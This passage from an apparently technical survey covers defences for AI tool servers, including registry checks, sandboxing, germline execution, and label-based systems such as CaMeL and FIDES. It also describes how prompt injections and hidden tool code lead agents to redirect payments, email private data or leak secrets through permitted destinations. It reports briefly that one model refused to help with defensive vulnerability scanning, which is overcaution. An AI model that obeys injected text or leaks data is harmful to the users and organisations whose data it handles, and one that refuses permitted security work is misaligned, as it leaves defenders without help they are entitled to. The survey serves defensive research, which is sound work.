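A registry that automatically blocked every flagged server in the first case would shut out a quarter of its honest publishers to stop six attackers. It would also give the other four attackers a clean report they could advertise. For an alert to be right half the time, the scanner would have to wrongly flag only about 6 harmless servers in 10,000. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 clean servers, but that test is too small to establish such a low false-alarm rate, because it can't rule out a true rate of 2%.

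Scanners are more useful for deciding which servers a person should review first. A registry can act automatically on a narrow set of high-confidence findings, such as a known malicious library, and send the rest to a reviewer.

### What registries check

The official MCP Registry verifies names. Publishers must log in to a GitHub account to use a name tied to it, and must prove that they control a web domain to use a name based on it. This makes it harder to impersonate a known company. The registry doesn't vet the code, and leaves scanning and selection to the catalogues that draw on its entries.

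Some of these catalogues are curated, meaning the operator chooses which servers to list. Anthropic and OpenAI also review submissions to the app directories in their own products, and Microsoft sets requirements for servers in the Windows registry. Human review can catch a misleading description that a scanner would miss, but it makes the operator a gatekeeper and covers far fewer servers than an open registry lists. Reviewers usually see only how a remote server behaves during the review.

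Many other catalogues only collect links. Li and Gao studied 67,057 servers in six registries in mid-2025 and found that four of the registries mostly pointed to code on GitHub. A publisher can lose control of the linked address while the listing remains. GitHub lets anyone register a deleted account's name after 90 days, and Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to account names available for registration. Another 304 relied on GitHub forwarding visitors from a renamed account. If someone else claims the old name and recreates the repository, the forwarding stops and the listing leads to the new owner's code.

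They also found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had pasted into public configuration examples. Five still worked, and anyone who copied one of those could have gained access to the owner's repositories and altered a legitimate server.

About 1% of the listings in the four registries were hijackable. Li and Gao reported the problems, so the registries may have fixed some of them. An ownership check at publication wouldn't have prevented most of these cases, because the owner was genuine at that point. A registry has to repeat the check and should treat a deleted or renamed account as a new publisher.

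### Paying for a certificate

In certification, an independent company examines a server and signs a statement of the result. The publisher usually pays, because users of a free tool have little reason to fund an audit that benefits everyone else. This gives the certifier a reason to be lenient, since publishers can switch to another certifier.

Lenient certification can also attract dishonest publishers, who may gain more from a seal than well-known companies that people already trust. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) found this pattern among websites by comparing their privacy seals with independent safety ratings. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known seal company at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, did not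 show the same pattern.

Certifying tool servers could backfire, but the result for the stricter seal in Edelman's study suggests that it doesn't have to. The study also suggests that a certifier should publish its tests, report how many applicants fail, and withdraw certificates when servers break the rules. A host would also need to know what the certifier tested, because a certificate might cover only the publisher's identity or might follow a full review of the code.

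A certification result applies only to the version the certifier examined. MCP Observatory's servers averaged 3,657 releases a day over the thirty days to 6 September, or about one release per server every twenty days, although a few busy projects probably account for much of the total. At that average rate, a server would change four times during a 90-day certificate. The Observatory's own grades have the same problem. In September, 20,417 of them were stale and another 8,010 were pending.

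Some servers change more than their code. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covers all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, half had changed their advertised description, packages or network addresses, and two in five had done so without changing their identifier. The paper also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Many of these moves were probably innocent, such as a switch to a cheaper hosting company. But a host application that matched certificates to servers by name alone would have sent its data to a machine the certifier never examined.

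Many servers don't last long enough for certification to matter. Padilla confirmed 464 live servers in one round of measurement and found that 41.6% of them had disappeared three days later.

A certifier can avoid some of this by certifying a hash of the code and tool definitions instead of a name. A remote server's code can change without the certifier seeing it, so the certifier would also have to repeat the tests or rely on a hardware report.

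Choosing which servers to retest is also difficult. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) argues, based on 89 days of measurements, that starting with the servers that have changed the most leaves too much uncovered. Its author sells a scanning service, though the recommendation rests on separate data.

A recent date on a certificate can also be misleading. According to the documentation for *MCP Trust Registry*, a project that grades servers, a fresh signature on its list shows only that someone recently authorised publication. The scans behind the grades may be older, so the project dates each scan and treats it as stale after 90 days.

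### Cheaper review for defenders and attackers

A large registry or AI company could now afford to scan every release automatically with either AI-Infra-Guard or VIPER-MCP. AI-Infra-Guard cost about $0.50 and took ten minutes per server in 2025, so scanning all 3,657 daily releases at that price would cost about $1,800 a day. VIPER-MCP takes an average of 15 minutes per server, so roughly 40 copies running around the clock could keep up.

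The harder part is checking the alerts. Oliveira and Fiser's first agent produced nearly one alert per repository. At that rate, each day's releases would produce more than 3,000 alerts, most of them wrong. Stronger models help most if they can also check the alerts, as VIPER-MCP does by carrying out an attack on a test copy. Its large scan used GPT-5.4, and newer models should be able to confirm more kinds of flaw.

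Safety training can make a model less useful for scanning servers. When Sun and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan and assess the attacks, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in at most 2 of the 130 vulnerable servers, because the model refused to help. With Llama 3.3, which anyone can download and run, it triggered flaws in up to 80. Defenders who use commercial models may therefore need special access for security work, while attackers can use an open model without permission.

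Attackers can run the same analysis on any server with public source code. Easier review helps defenders more than attackers if publishers fix the flaws quickly, which a large company might do. Nobody will fix an abandoned hobby project, so a registry may have to remove it.

Better models give defenders less of an advantage against malicious publishers. Zhao and colleagues found that an attacker could produce many distinct malicious servers at almost no cost. An attacker can also privately run a public scanner and revise a server until it passes, whereas the registry has to judge every submission correctly. Certifiers could make this harder by keeping some tests secret, but outsiders would then be less able to judge how reliable a certificate is.

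## Running every tool server in isolation

A malicious server can pass every check made before connection. Isolation, or sandboxing, limits the damage it can do, because the operating system restricts which files, programs and network addresses it can reach while it runs. The restrictions apply whatever the publisher's intent, so nobody has to judge that intent beforehand.

### How an operating system confines a local server

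To open a file, start another program or connect to the network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most ways of confining a program change how the kernel responds to these requests.

The simplest way to isolate a server is to run it under its own user account. The kernel already stops one account from opening another's private files, so the server can't read an SSH key in the user's home directory. It can still read files that are open to every account and connect to any network address.

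A container gives the server its own file tree, process list and network connection. The server can access only the folders the host places in the container, and the host can make them read-only. The open-source program ToolHive runs every MCP server this way (Pogorelec, *ToolHive*, 2026).

Containers share the host machine's kernel, so a bug in the kernel or the container software can let a server escape. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a flaw in runc, a component that many container systems use. The flaw, since patched, let a specially built container reach the host's files. Rashidi also cites a benchmark in which capable AI models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had planted in containers.

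A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is harder to escape than a container, but it uses more memory and usually starts more slowly. gVisor falls between the two. It handles most system calls in an ordinary program, so the confined software has much less contact with the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for Claude.ai, according to Willison (2026).

A host can also attach rules to an ordinary process. Apple's Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, Landlock restricts file access and seccomp filters system calls. In *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), Willison found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses all three. The commands it runs can write only to user-approved folders and have no outgoing network access by default.

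For more elaborate rules, Linux has eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Each program attaches to a hook, a point in the kernel's work such as opening a file. The kernel first checks that the program will finish and won't misuse memory, so a faulty rule can't crash the machine, as *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains. This check also limits how complicated a rule can be. The programs can store data between runs, so a rule can depend on what a process did earlier.

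If the host instead inspected each command before running it, it couldn't monitor the processes that the command then starts. NVIDIA therefore recommends operating-system controls, which cover every process in the sandbox. Lists of forbidden commands are particularly weak. In one study that Rashidi reviews, researchers tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and could defeat 69% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass.

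File rules need to be combined with egress control, which limits where on the network a program may send data. Without it, a server can send out anything it is allowed to read. Passwords and access keys are best kept out of the sandbox, since a server can't leak a credential it never receives. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the credential to approved requests.

### When the server is remote

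The host can't do any of this to a remote server, because the publisher controls the kernel that server runs on. The host can only decide whether to connect, what to send and which linked accounts to offer, and the publisher can keep any data it receives.

If a tool server's code is available, an organisation can run its own copy in a container. This helps less when the server mainly passes requests to an online service, because that service still receives the data. Such servers are probably common, since most popular servers need outgoing network access.

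### AgentBound: a permission list for each server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts the permission system of Android phones to MCP. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the access it needs, such as reading files, running commands or using the network. AgentBound runs the server in a container that allows only the access that the manifest lists and the user permits.

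The manifest deliberately lists only general kinds of access. A documentation tool might request permission to read files, and the user chooses the folder in a dialog when first running it. A web tool has to name the address it will contact. A developer can set such details in advance for a server that only ever uses one address, but a folder that changes from run to run needs approval each time. AgentBound stops the server if anyone tries to add a kind of access that isn't in the manifest.

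Few developers will write manifests unprompted, so Bühler and colleagues generated them for 296 popular servers. One language model read each server's code and documentation and drafted five versions of its manifest, and a stronger model merged them. The work cost $99.25, including a second set of manifests in Android's vocabulary for comparison. Of the 296 servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files.

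The team's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on few replies. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and about 71 never answered. About 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it, so the figure appears to be 17 out of 21. In a more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated manifests matched 28 of them exactly. Most of the others differed by one permission. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions the generator had left out. Those mistakes are safer because a server that lacks a permission stops working and someone notices, whereas an unneeded permission can go unnoticed for years.

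A bigger problem is that a manifest derived from code records what the code does, including anything it shouldn't do. If a weather server secretly reads SSH keys, an accurate manifest will include permission to read files. Someone then has to notice that a weather server shouldn't need that permission. Rashidi found a similar gap across the research on agent sandboxes, where every enforcement mechanism depends on the policy's author being honest.

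The attack tests avoided this problem because the manifests came from harmless versions of the servers or from the researchers. The researchers tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight, including a maps server that secretly switched to the attacker's address, and partly stopped a ninth.

None of the five failures involved forbidden access. In one, a server that tells the time had a poisoned description instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. The container isolated the time server's process but didn't stop its description from reaching the model. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that all four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context.

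AgentBound adds little delay. In the tests, starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, not counting downloads, and each later operation took an average of 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds longer.

However, its network rules leave a gap, because the container installs the server's package before it blocks other destinations. Packages from npm can run code during installation, so a malicious one may be able to act before the block takes effect. A host could close this gap by installing the package in a separate container that holds no user data.

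### Fewer consent prompts

A sandboxed coding agent can run commands without asking and prompt the user only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a similar change, in which commands run automatically but without network access. Cursor's sandboxed agents reportedly stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

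The two figures measure different things, and both come from companies promoting the feature. They also don't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. People may do so, since Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands more often early in a session than after dozens of prompts. The remaining prompts can also be more informative. In the code editor Zed, an agent requesting to leave the sandbox must state which extra privileges it needs and why, although a hijacked agent could write a convincing reason.

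The 84% figure mostly concerns shell commands, not tool servers. Anthropic warns in its documentation that MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine, outside Claude Code's built-in sandbox. A user can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which confines the servers too. But the agent and all its servers then share one sandbox, so a malicious server may be able to read whatever the others can. A separate sandbox for each server, as in AgentBound, avoids that.

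### MCPGuard-Dynamic: kernel rules for each call

Meta open-sourced MCPGuard-Dynamic in May 2026. It uses eBPF to control which files a server can open, which programs it can run and which destinations it can contact. It can also reapply its policy on every call, so a server with one tool for reading contracts and another for checking exchange rates could have file access when the contract tool is called and network access when the exchange-rate tool is called.

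*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested MCPGuard-Dynamic against servers with valid signatures and hidden malicious code. In each session, an agent made six tool calls to summarise personnel and board documents, send an invoice to an online service that extracts text from scans, and post a summary of a press release on a public blog. The researchers wrote policies that gave each server only the access it needed, and ran each of MCPGuard-Dynamic's seven configurations three times.

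A server that tried to connect directly to an unlisted address leaked data in all nine runs without the eBPF kernel rules and in none of the 12 runs with them. But another server leaked data from earlier calls in all 21 runs by hiding it in its next request to the permitted text-extraction service. A third, which added files it could read but didn't need, also succeeded every time.

Reapplying the policy on every call didn't help, because the server's process kept running between calls and kept its memory. The comparison measured only leaks, so it doesn't show how much time MCPGuard-Dynamic's checks add.

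### Leaks to a permitted destination

Suppose a company uses a tool that reads scanned documents. Company policy lets the text-extraction service receive finance documents but not personnel records. The agent first uses the tool on a salary sheet that should stay on the machine, and hidden code in the tool keeps a copy in memory. When the agent later sends an invoice to the service, the hidden code attaches the salary sheet. The request goes through because the signature is valid and the destination is on the list of allowed destinations.

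Restarting the tool after each call would erase the stored copy, but it wouldn't help if the agent gave the tool both documents in one call, the invoice to read and the salary sheet for reference. The hidden code could then copy the salary sheet into the request for the invoice without storing anything.

An attacker can collect the data at a destination that belongs to the tool's publisher, or through an account on a legitimate service. A filter that searches outgoing requests for confidential text is unreliable because hidden code can scramble the text first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised the designs of its own products after failures along permitted network paths.

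Aun and colleagues also had a language model write many versions of hidden code for a note-reading tool. They kept 91 that worked normally and leaked data when nothing stopped them. An allowlist of the kind AgentBound and MCPGuard-Dynamic use stopped all 71 that sent the data to an attacker's own address, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted address.

The 78% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many attacks allowlists stop, because the researchers' instructions to the model determined the mix of attacks, and an attacker who expects an allowlist will choose a permitted destination. Allowlists still force the attacker to find one, which can be difficult if the list contains only a company's internal systems but is much easier if it includes a large public site where anyone can open an account.

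### Germline execution: a disposable copy for each group of recipients

Aun and colleagues address the problem by controlling which data the tool's code can access. They call this germline execution, after the biological theory that changes to an organism's body don't pass to its offspring.

The host starts each tool once, in a clean parent process called the germline, which loads the tool's code but never receives user data. For every call, the host makes temporary copies of this process, which is much faster than starting the tool again. A trusted program, the broker, gives each copy its data and handles all its network requests. Before making a copy, the broker checks that the parent has no other threads, unexpected open connections or shared memory through which data could enter. It refuses to run any tool that fails these checks.

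The organisation using the tool puts labels on its data and decides which labels each recipient may see. A recipient is either an online destination or someone who gets the tool's result, usually the agent. If ℓ(*x*) is the set of labels on item *x*, and *c*(*d*) is the set that recipient *d* may see, then *d* may receive

*V*(*d*) = {*x* : ℓ(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*)},

that is, every item whose labels all fall within the recipient's permitted set. In the example, the invoice has the label *finance* and the salary sheet has the label *hr*. The text-extraction service may see only *finance*, while the agent may see both. A call that uses both documents then runs as follows:

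1. The broker groups the recipients by what they may see. It uses the labels and the destinations that the tool's publisher declared in advance, without reading the documents. Here the service and the agent need separate copies.
2. The first copy receives the invoice. It gets the salary sheet's name but an empty file.
3. This copy asks to send the invoice to the service. The broker sends the request, records it and passes back the reply. It then discards the copy's result and shuts the copy down.
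4. The second copy receives both documents. It also tries to contact the service, but the broker doesn't send this request. If the request is identical to the first copy's, the second copy gets the recorded reply. Otherwise it gets a placeholder.
5. The second copy returns its result to the agent, with both labels attached, and the broker shuts it down.

Hidden code runs in both copies, but the first has no salary data to steal, and the second can't reach the service. If the second copy's request differs because it contains salary data, the broker also has evidence against the tool. The broker can rerun the tool later to confirm that the salary sheet caused the difference.

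Some legitimate tools need to keep data between calls, such as a login session. A tool's ordinary memory disappears with each copy, so these tools can store the data with the broker instead. The broker gives it only to later copies whose recipients are allowed to see it.

The broker has to make a copy for every declared destination, even one that a call may never contact. If it waited until the copy holding the salary sheet tried to contact the service, that copy could signal a secret by contacting it or not. In a test of this shortcut, a malicious tool leaked a 64-bit secret without error, one bit per call. It leaked nothing when the broker made copies for all declared destinations.

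### What the tests and the proof cover

The main test used 51 attacks, each run three times, for a total of 153 runs. Aun and colleagues planted unique markers in the confidential data and checked whether any reached a recipient that wasn't allowed to see it. The first four rows of the table add defences one at a time.

| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 |
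| Labels on tool results | 108 |
| Limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| New process for every call | 15 |
| Germline execution with one copy for all recipients | 9 |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

Starting a new process for every call removed most of the leaks that remained after confinement, so a host could get much of the benefit without labels for each recipient. But this is slow: calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds under germline execution, 2 to 28 times faster than with a new process. Copies run one after another, and a call that needed three took 97 milliseconds, but 31 of the 33 calls in the harmless test session needed only one.

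The method also worked with four unmodified MCP servers. In 780 calls, their output was the same as without protection, except for the current time. Typical calls took 39 to 110 milliseconds, up from 1 to 18, but this delay is small compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so zero leaks in 153 runs is weaker evidence than it may seem. Their proof matters more, because it covers any code the tool might contain. It shows that the requests reaching a destination can't depend on the contents of items that the destination may not see, a form of what security researchers call noninterference. The proof depends on several assumptions:

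- The kernel, the broker and the signature check work correctly, and the copies can't escape their confinement.
- The parent process holds no user data.
- The organisation's labels and permissions are right.
- The broker treats a destination's reply as if it contained everything that destination may see.
- The name of the tool, the arguments of the call and the names of the documents are not secret.

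The proof also doesn't cover timing. A tool could signal a secret by sending a request early or late, and running the copies one after another reduces this leak but doesn't remove it. Germline execution doesn't stop harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting a file.

Remote servers get weaker protection because the host can't copy a process on someone else's machine. The broker can still label their replies cautiously, which prevents some leaks but also blocks harmless uses. In one test with an honest remote tool, cautious labels stopped all three attempts to post its results publicly, while ordinary labels stopped only one.

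The assumption about arguments is probably the hardest to meet in MCP. In the experiments, arguments held only file paths and simple settings, and confidential content travelled separately as labelled documents. In ordinary use, a model often writes confidential content, such as the body of an email, into the arguments. Germline execution would treat that text as public and give it to every copy. To protect it, the host would have to move the text into a labelled item and identify which documents the model used to write it.

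## Tracking where data came from across tool calls

Germline execution protects documents inside a tool, but not the text a model writes into the tool's arguments. If the model has read a salary sheet and a stranger's email, the host can't easily tell which of them shaped the message the model is about to send. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them over to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

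### Labels and two rules

A label records who may see the data (confidentiality) and how far its source is trusted (integrity). In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses a finer confidentiality label that lists everyone allowed to read the data.

The labels form a lattice ordered by strictness. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. The join of public and secret is secret, and the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. For lists of readers, the join keeps only the names on both lists. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

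The first rule is that an output carries the join of its inputs' labels. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

The second is that data may reach a recipient only if the recipient is cleared for its label:

ℓ(*x*) ⊑ *c*(*r*),

where *c*(*r*) is the clearance of recipient *r* and ⊑ means "no stricter than". With lists of readers, this means that every recipient must be on the data's list.

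Integrity labels support a similar check on actions. For instance, a host can block a payment call that the model generated after reading untrusted text.

### Noninterference and its exceptions

The aim of confidentiality labels is noninterference, which means that what a recipient observes does not depend on data it may not see. Suppose an agent *P* runs twice, on inputs *x* and *y* that differ only in their secrets. An outsider should observe the same thing both times:

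Obs(*P*(*x*)) = Obs(*P*(*y*)).

Language models choose their words partly at random, so for them the condition is that each possible observation is equally likely in both cases.

This rules out indirect leaks as well as copying. If an agent emails an outsider only when a bank balance exceeds a threshold, even a blank email reveals something about the balance. Security engineers call this an implicit flow.

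Full noninterference would also forbid much ordinary work, such as publishing a total based on confidential sales figures. Declassification is a deliberate exception that lowers the confidentiality label of some data. Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity. It marks untrusted data as trusted, perhaps because the user has checked it. An attacker must not be able to trigger either, so a common restriction is to allow declassification only when the decision to release the data comes from a trusted context.

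### A summary with labels at every step

Suppose Ana asks an agent to read an email from a stranger and a confidential price sheet, then send a summary to her colleague Ben. Only Ana and Ben may see the sheet.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | trusted | anyone |
| The stranger's email | untrusted | anyone |
| The model's context after reading the email | untrusted | anyone |
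| The price sheet | trusted | Ana, Ben |
| The model's context after reading both | untrusted | Ana, Ben |
| The summary | untrusted | Ana, Ben |

Ben is on the summary's list of readers, so the confidentiality check allows the message. If hidden text in the email fools the model into trying to send the summary to the stranger too, the host still refuses, because the stranger is not on the list. If Ana wants the stranger to have the summary, she has to declassify it.

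The integrity label causes more difficulty because the model decided to send the message after reading untrusted text. A host that requires a trusted decision for every email would block the one to Ben as well. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser policy for tools that send data out. It allows a call if either the decision is trusted or all the recipients are allowed to read the data. Ben then gets his summary, though the stranger's email may have made it misleading.

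### Why language models are a hard case

In an ordinary program, an interpreter can track which variables go into each calculation. But a language model reads its whole context at once, and any sentence in it may affect any word of the output. The safe assumption is that every output carries the join of all the labels in the context. Labels can then only become stricter as a session goes on. This causes over-tainting, where one untrusted web page makes every later decision untrusted, even decisions it did not affect.

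Costa and colleagues measured how enforcing such policies affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. An ordinary agent based on GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings. When the host enforced policies on conservatively labelled data, with no attacker present, the average fell to 42%.

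The usual remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the context in which the model makes decisions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using a privileged model that plans the work and calls the tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted data but has no tools. The privileged model never reads untrusted data and refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without seeing their contents. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, add labels to this pattern in different ways.

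### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind's CaMeL fixes a weakness in the two-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The planner would then send the document to the attacker without having read the injection.

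In CaMeL, the planner sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. For Ana's task it might write:

```
mail = read_email("latest")
sheet = read_file("prices")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", mail, sheet)
send_email(to="ben@example.com", body=summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program one step at a time. It stores each tool's result in a variable and records which variables depend on which others, so `summary` gets the labels of both `mail` and `sheet`. (CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although security engineers normally use that word for a reference that grants the right to use something.) Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against that tool's policy. Ben's address came from Ana's request, so it is trusted. If the program had extracted the address from the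 email, the interpreter could block the call or ask Ana about it.

The stranger's email can distort the summary and affect which of the program's existing lines run, but it can't add a line. If the program notifies Ben whenever an email is urgent, a stranger can trigger the notification by writing an urgent email. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues exploited this in a web-browsing agent in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). The agent's plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead it to the attacker's website.

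Writing the whole plan in advance also limits what the agent can do. It can't carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps are in data the planner never sees. Operating a computer is similarly difficult because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and their agent with this protection kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that lacked it.

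### What later tests of CaMeL found

The 2025 CaMeL paper reported that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later reruns support this for security but not for usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the completion rate fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. Sixteen tasks make a small sample, and many banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is what CaMeL handles worst. But another team got a similar result on the Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its policies on.

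CaMeL blocked all 588 attacks that Garby and colleagues scored with the policies on, and all but 5 of 622 with them off. The fixed plan therefore stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. In two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a step that would never appear in a program for the user's task.

CaMeL's policies are its only protection against attacks that change the data in steps the agent already plans to take. An attacker who knows about CaMeL would try this. AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make an agent do something new, so they do little to test the policies.

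Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In one, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" in a branch that runs only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the branch doesn't run, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Another leak comes from the loop outside the interpreter that reruns failed programs. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can reveal one bit of secret data, and enough repetitions could reveal all of it. These leaks are hard to exploit because an attacker can't dictate the program, but they show that CaMeL doesn't provide noninterference.

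Garby and colleagues checked the proof for their own system by computer. Its agent completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing labels throughout. Much of its advantage comes from endorsement, which lets the planner decide, before any untrusted data arrives, which data the program will treat as trusted. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement reduced completed tasks from 75% to 62.5%.

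Endorsement also let through the only two successful attacks in 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labelling the file as untrusted doesn't show whether the bill in it is genuine.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lets one model read data and write code as it goes, without the split between planner and interpreter. A programming language's type checker rejects code that would leak classified data. Agents using this design completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as those using CaMeL.

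CaMeL is also hard to move to new settings, because someone has to write and maintain a policy for the tools in each one. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of one benchmark because the researchers couldn't reproduce its interpreter and policies faithfully there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language, since features such as exceptions make it hard to determine in advance where data can go. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole run, such as that the agent must eventually cancel every temporary booking.

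### Agents that pass text to other agents

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent delegates work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies. The first fetched information about job applicants from a database, the second coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database.

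The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and followed their original programs. But the coordinator put a summary of that text into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planner read the hidden instruction and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the data keeps its labels and the receiving planner gets only the instructions. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. The fix lowered the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

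### FIDES: labels in the agent loop

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action and gets the result before choosing the next. The host labels every message and tool result and keeps a running label for the planner's context. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context, the host stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

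In Ana's case, the host would hide both the email and the price sheet:

1. The planner calls the two reading tools and receives two variable names.
2. It asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise the two variables. The host stores the answer in a third variable and labels it with the join, so it is untrusted and only Ana and Ben may read it.
3. The planner calls the email tool with Ben's address and the third variable. The host inserts the summary after checking the policy.

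The planner has read only trusted text, so its decision to send the email is also trusted, unlike a decision made by a single model that reads everything.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden data. Suppose Ana wants a calendar entry if an email proposes a meeting. The planner can ask the isolated model whether the email proposes one and allow only "yes" or "no". The host records this restriction in the label, and a policy can let the planner act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer while still refusing untrusted free text. The attacker then controls at most one bit, or log₂ *n* bits if the isolated model chooses from *n* options, which isn't enough to carry an instruction but can still do damage if the answer decides whether to pay an invoice.

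The planner can also open a variable and read all of it, which CaMeL doesn't allow. The context then takes on the variable's label, and the host restricts later actions accordingly.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It covers direct flows of secret data but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would in effect prevent an agent from doing anything publicly visible once it had read something confidential.

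### How many tasks FIDES can complete

The 2025 tests used GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

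FIDES completed half the tasks on average, recovering only part of what the ordinary agent lost. It did worse on travel, where the policies already allowed most of the necessary actions and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES led the ordinary agent with policy checks by an average of 16 percentage points, twice its lead with GPT-4o.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policy checks, 21 against FIDES without them, and none against FIDES with them. The last result depends on how they labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through data wrongly marked as trusted. They also left restricted answer formats out of these tests, so the results don't show how safe or useful that feature is.

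Kolluri and colleagues, who include most of the original team, later reran FIDES on newer models. Without human help, it completed 57.1% of tasks with GPT-5, compared with 50.3% with GPT-4o. When a person could approve any action the policy would otherwise block, FIDES with GPT-5 completed 78.9%, compared with 72.3% for an ordinary GPT-5 agent that needed approval for every consequential action. Much of the apparent loss of usefulness therefore comes from comparing an agent that gets no approvals with one that has unlimited permission.

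They then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that shows the planner the labels and policies so it can plan around them. With GPT-5, it completed 72.7% of tasks without help, and it needed about 7 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 41 for FIDES. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once, so a user can endorse an email containing ten jobs instead of approving ten separate actions.

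The security result assumes that the person approving always spots an attack, but most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. A mistaken endorsement is also worse than a mistaken approval, because any injection in the email can then influence everything the agent does next. With GPT-4o, Prudentia also cost more to run, averaging 3.9 cents per banking task, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for an ordinary agent with labels, though Prudentia had not been optimized for cost.

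### Hostile tools are outside both designs

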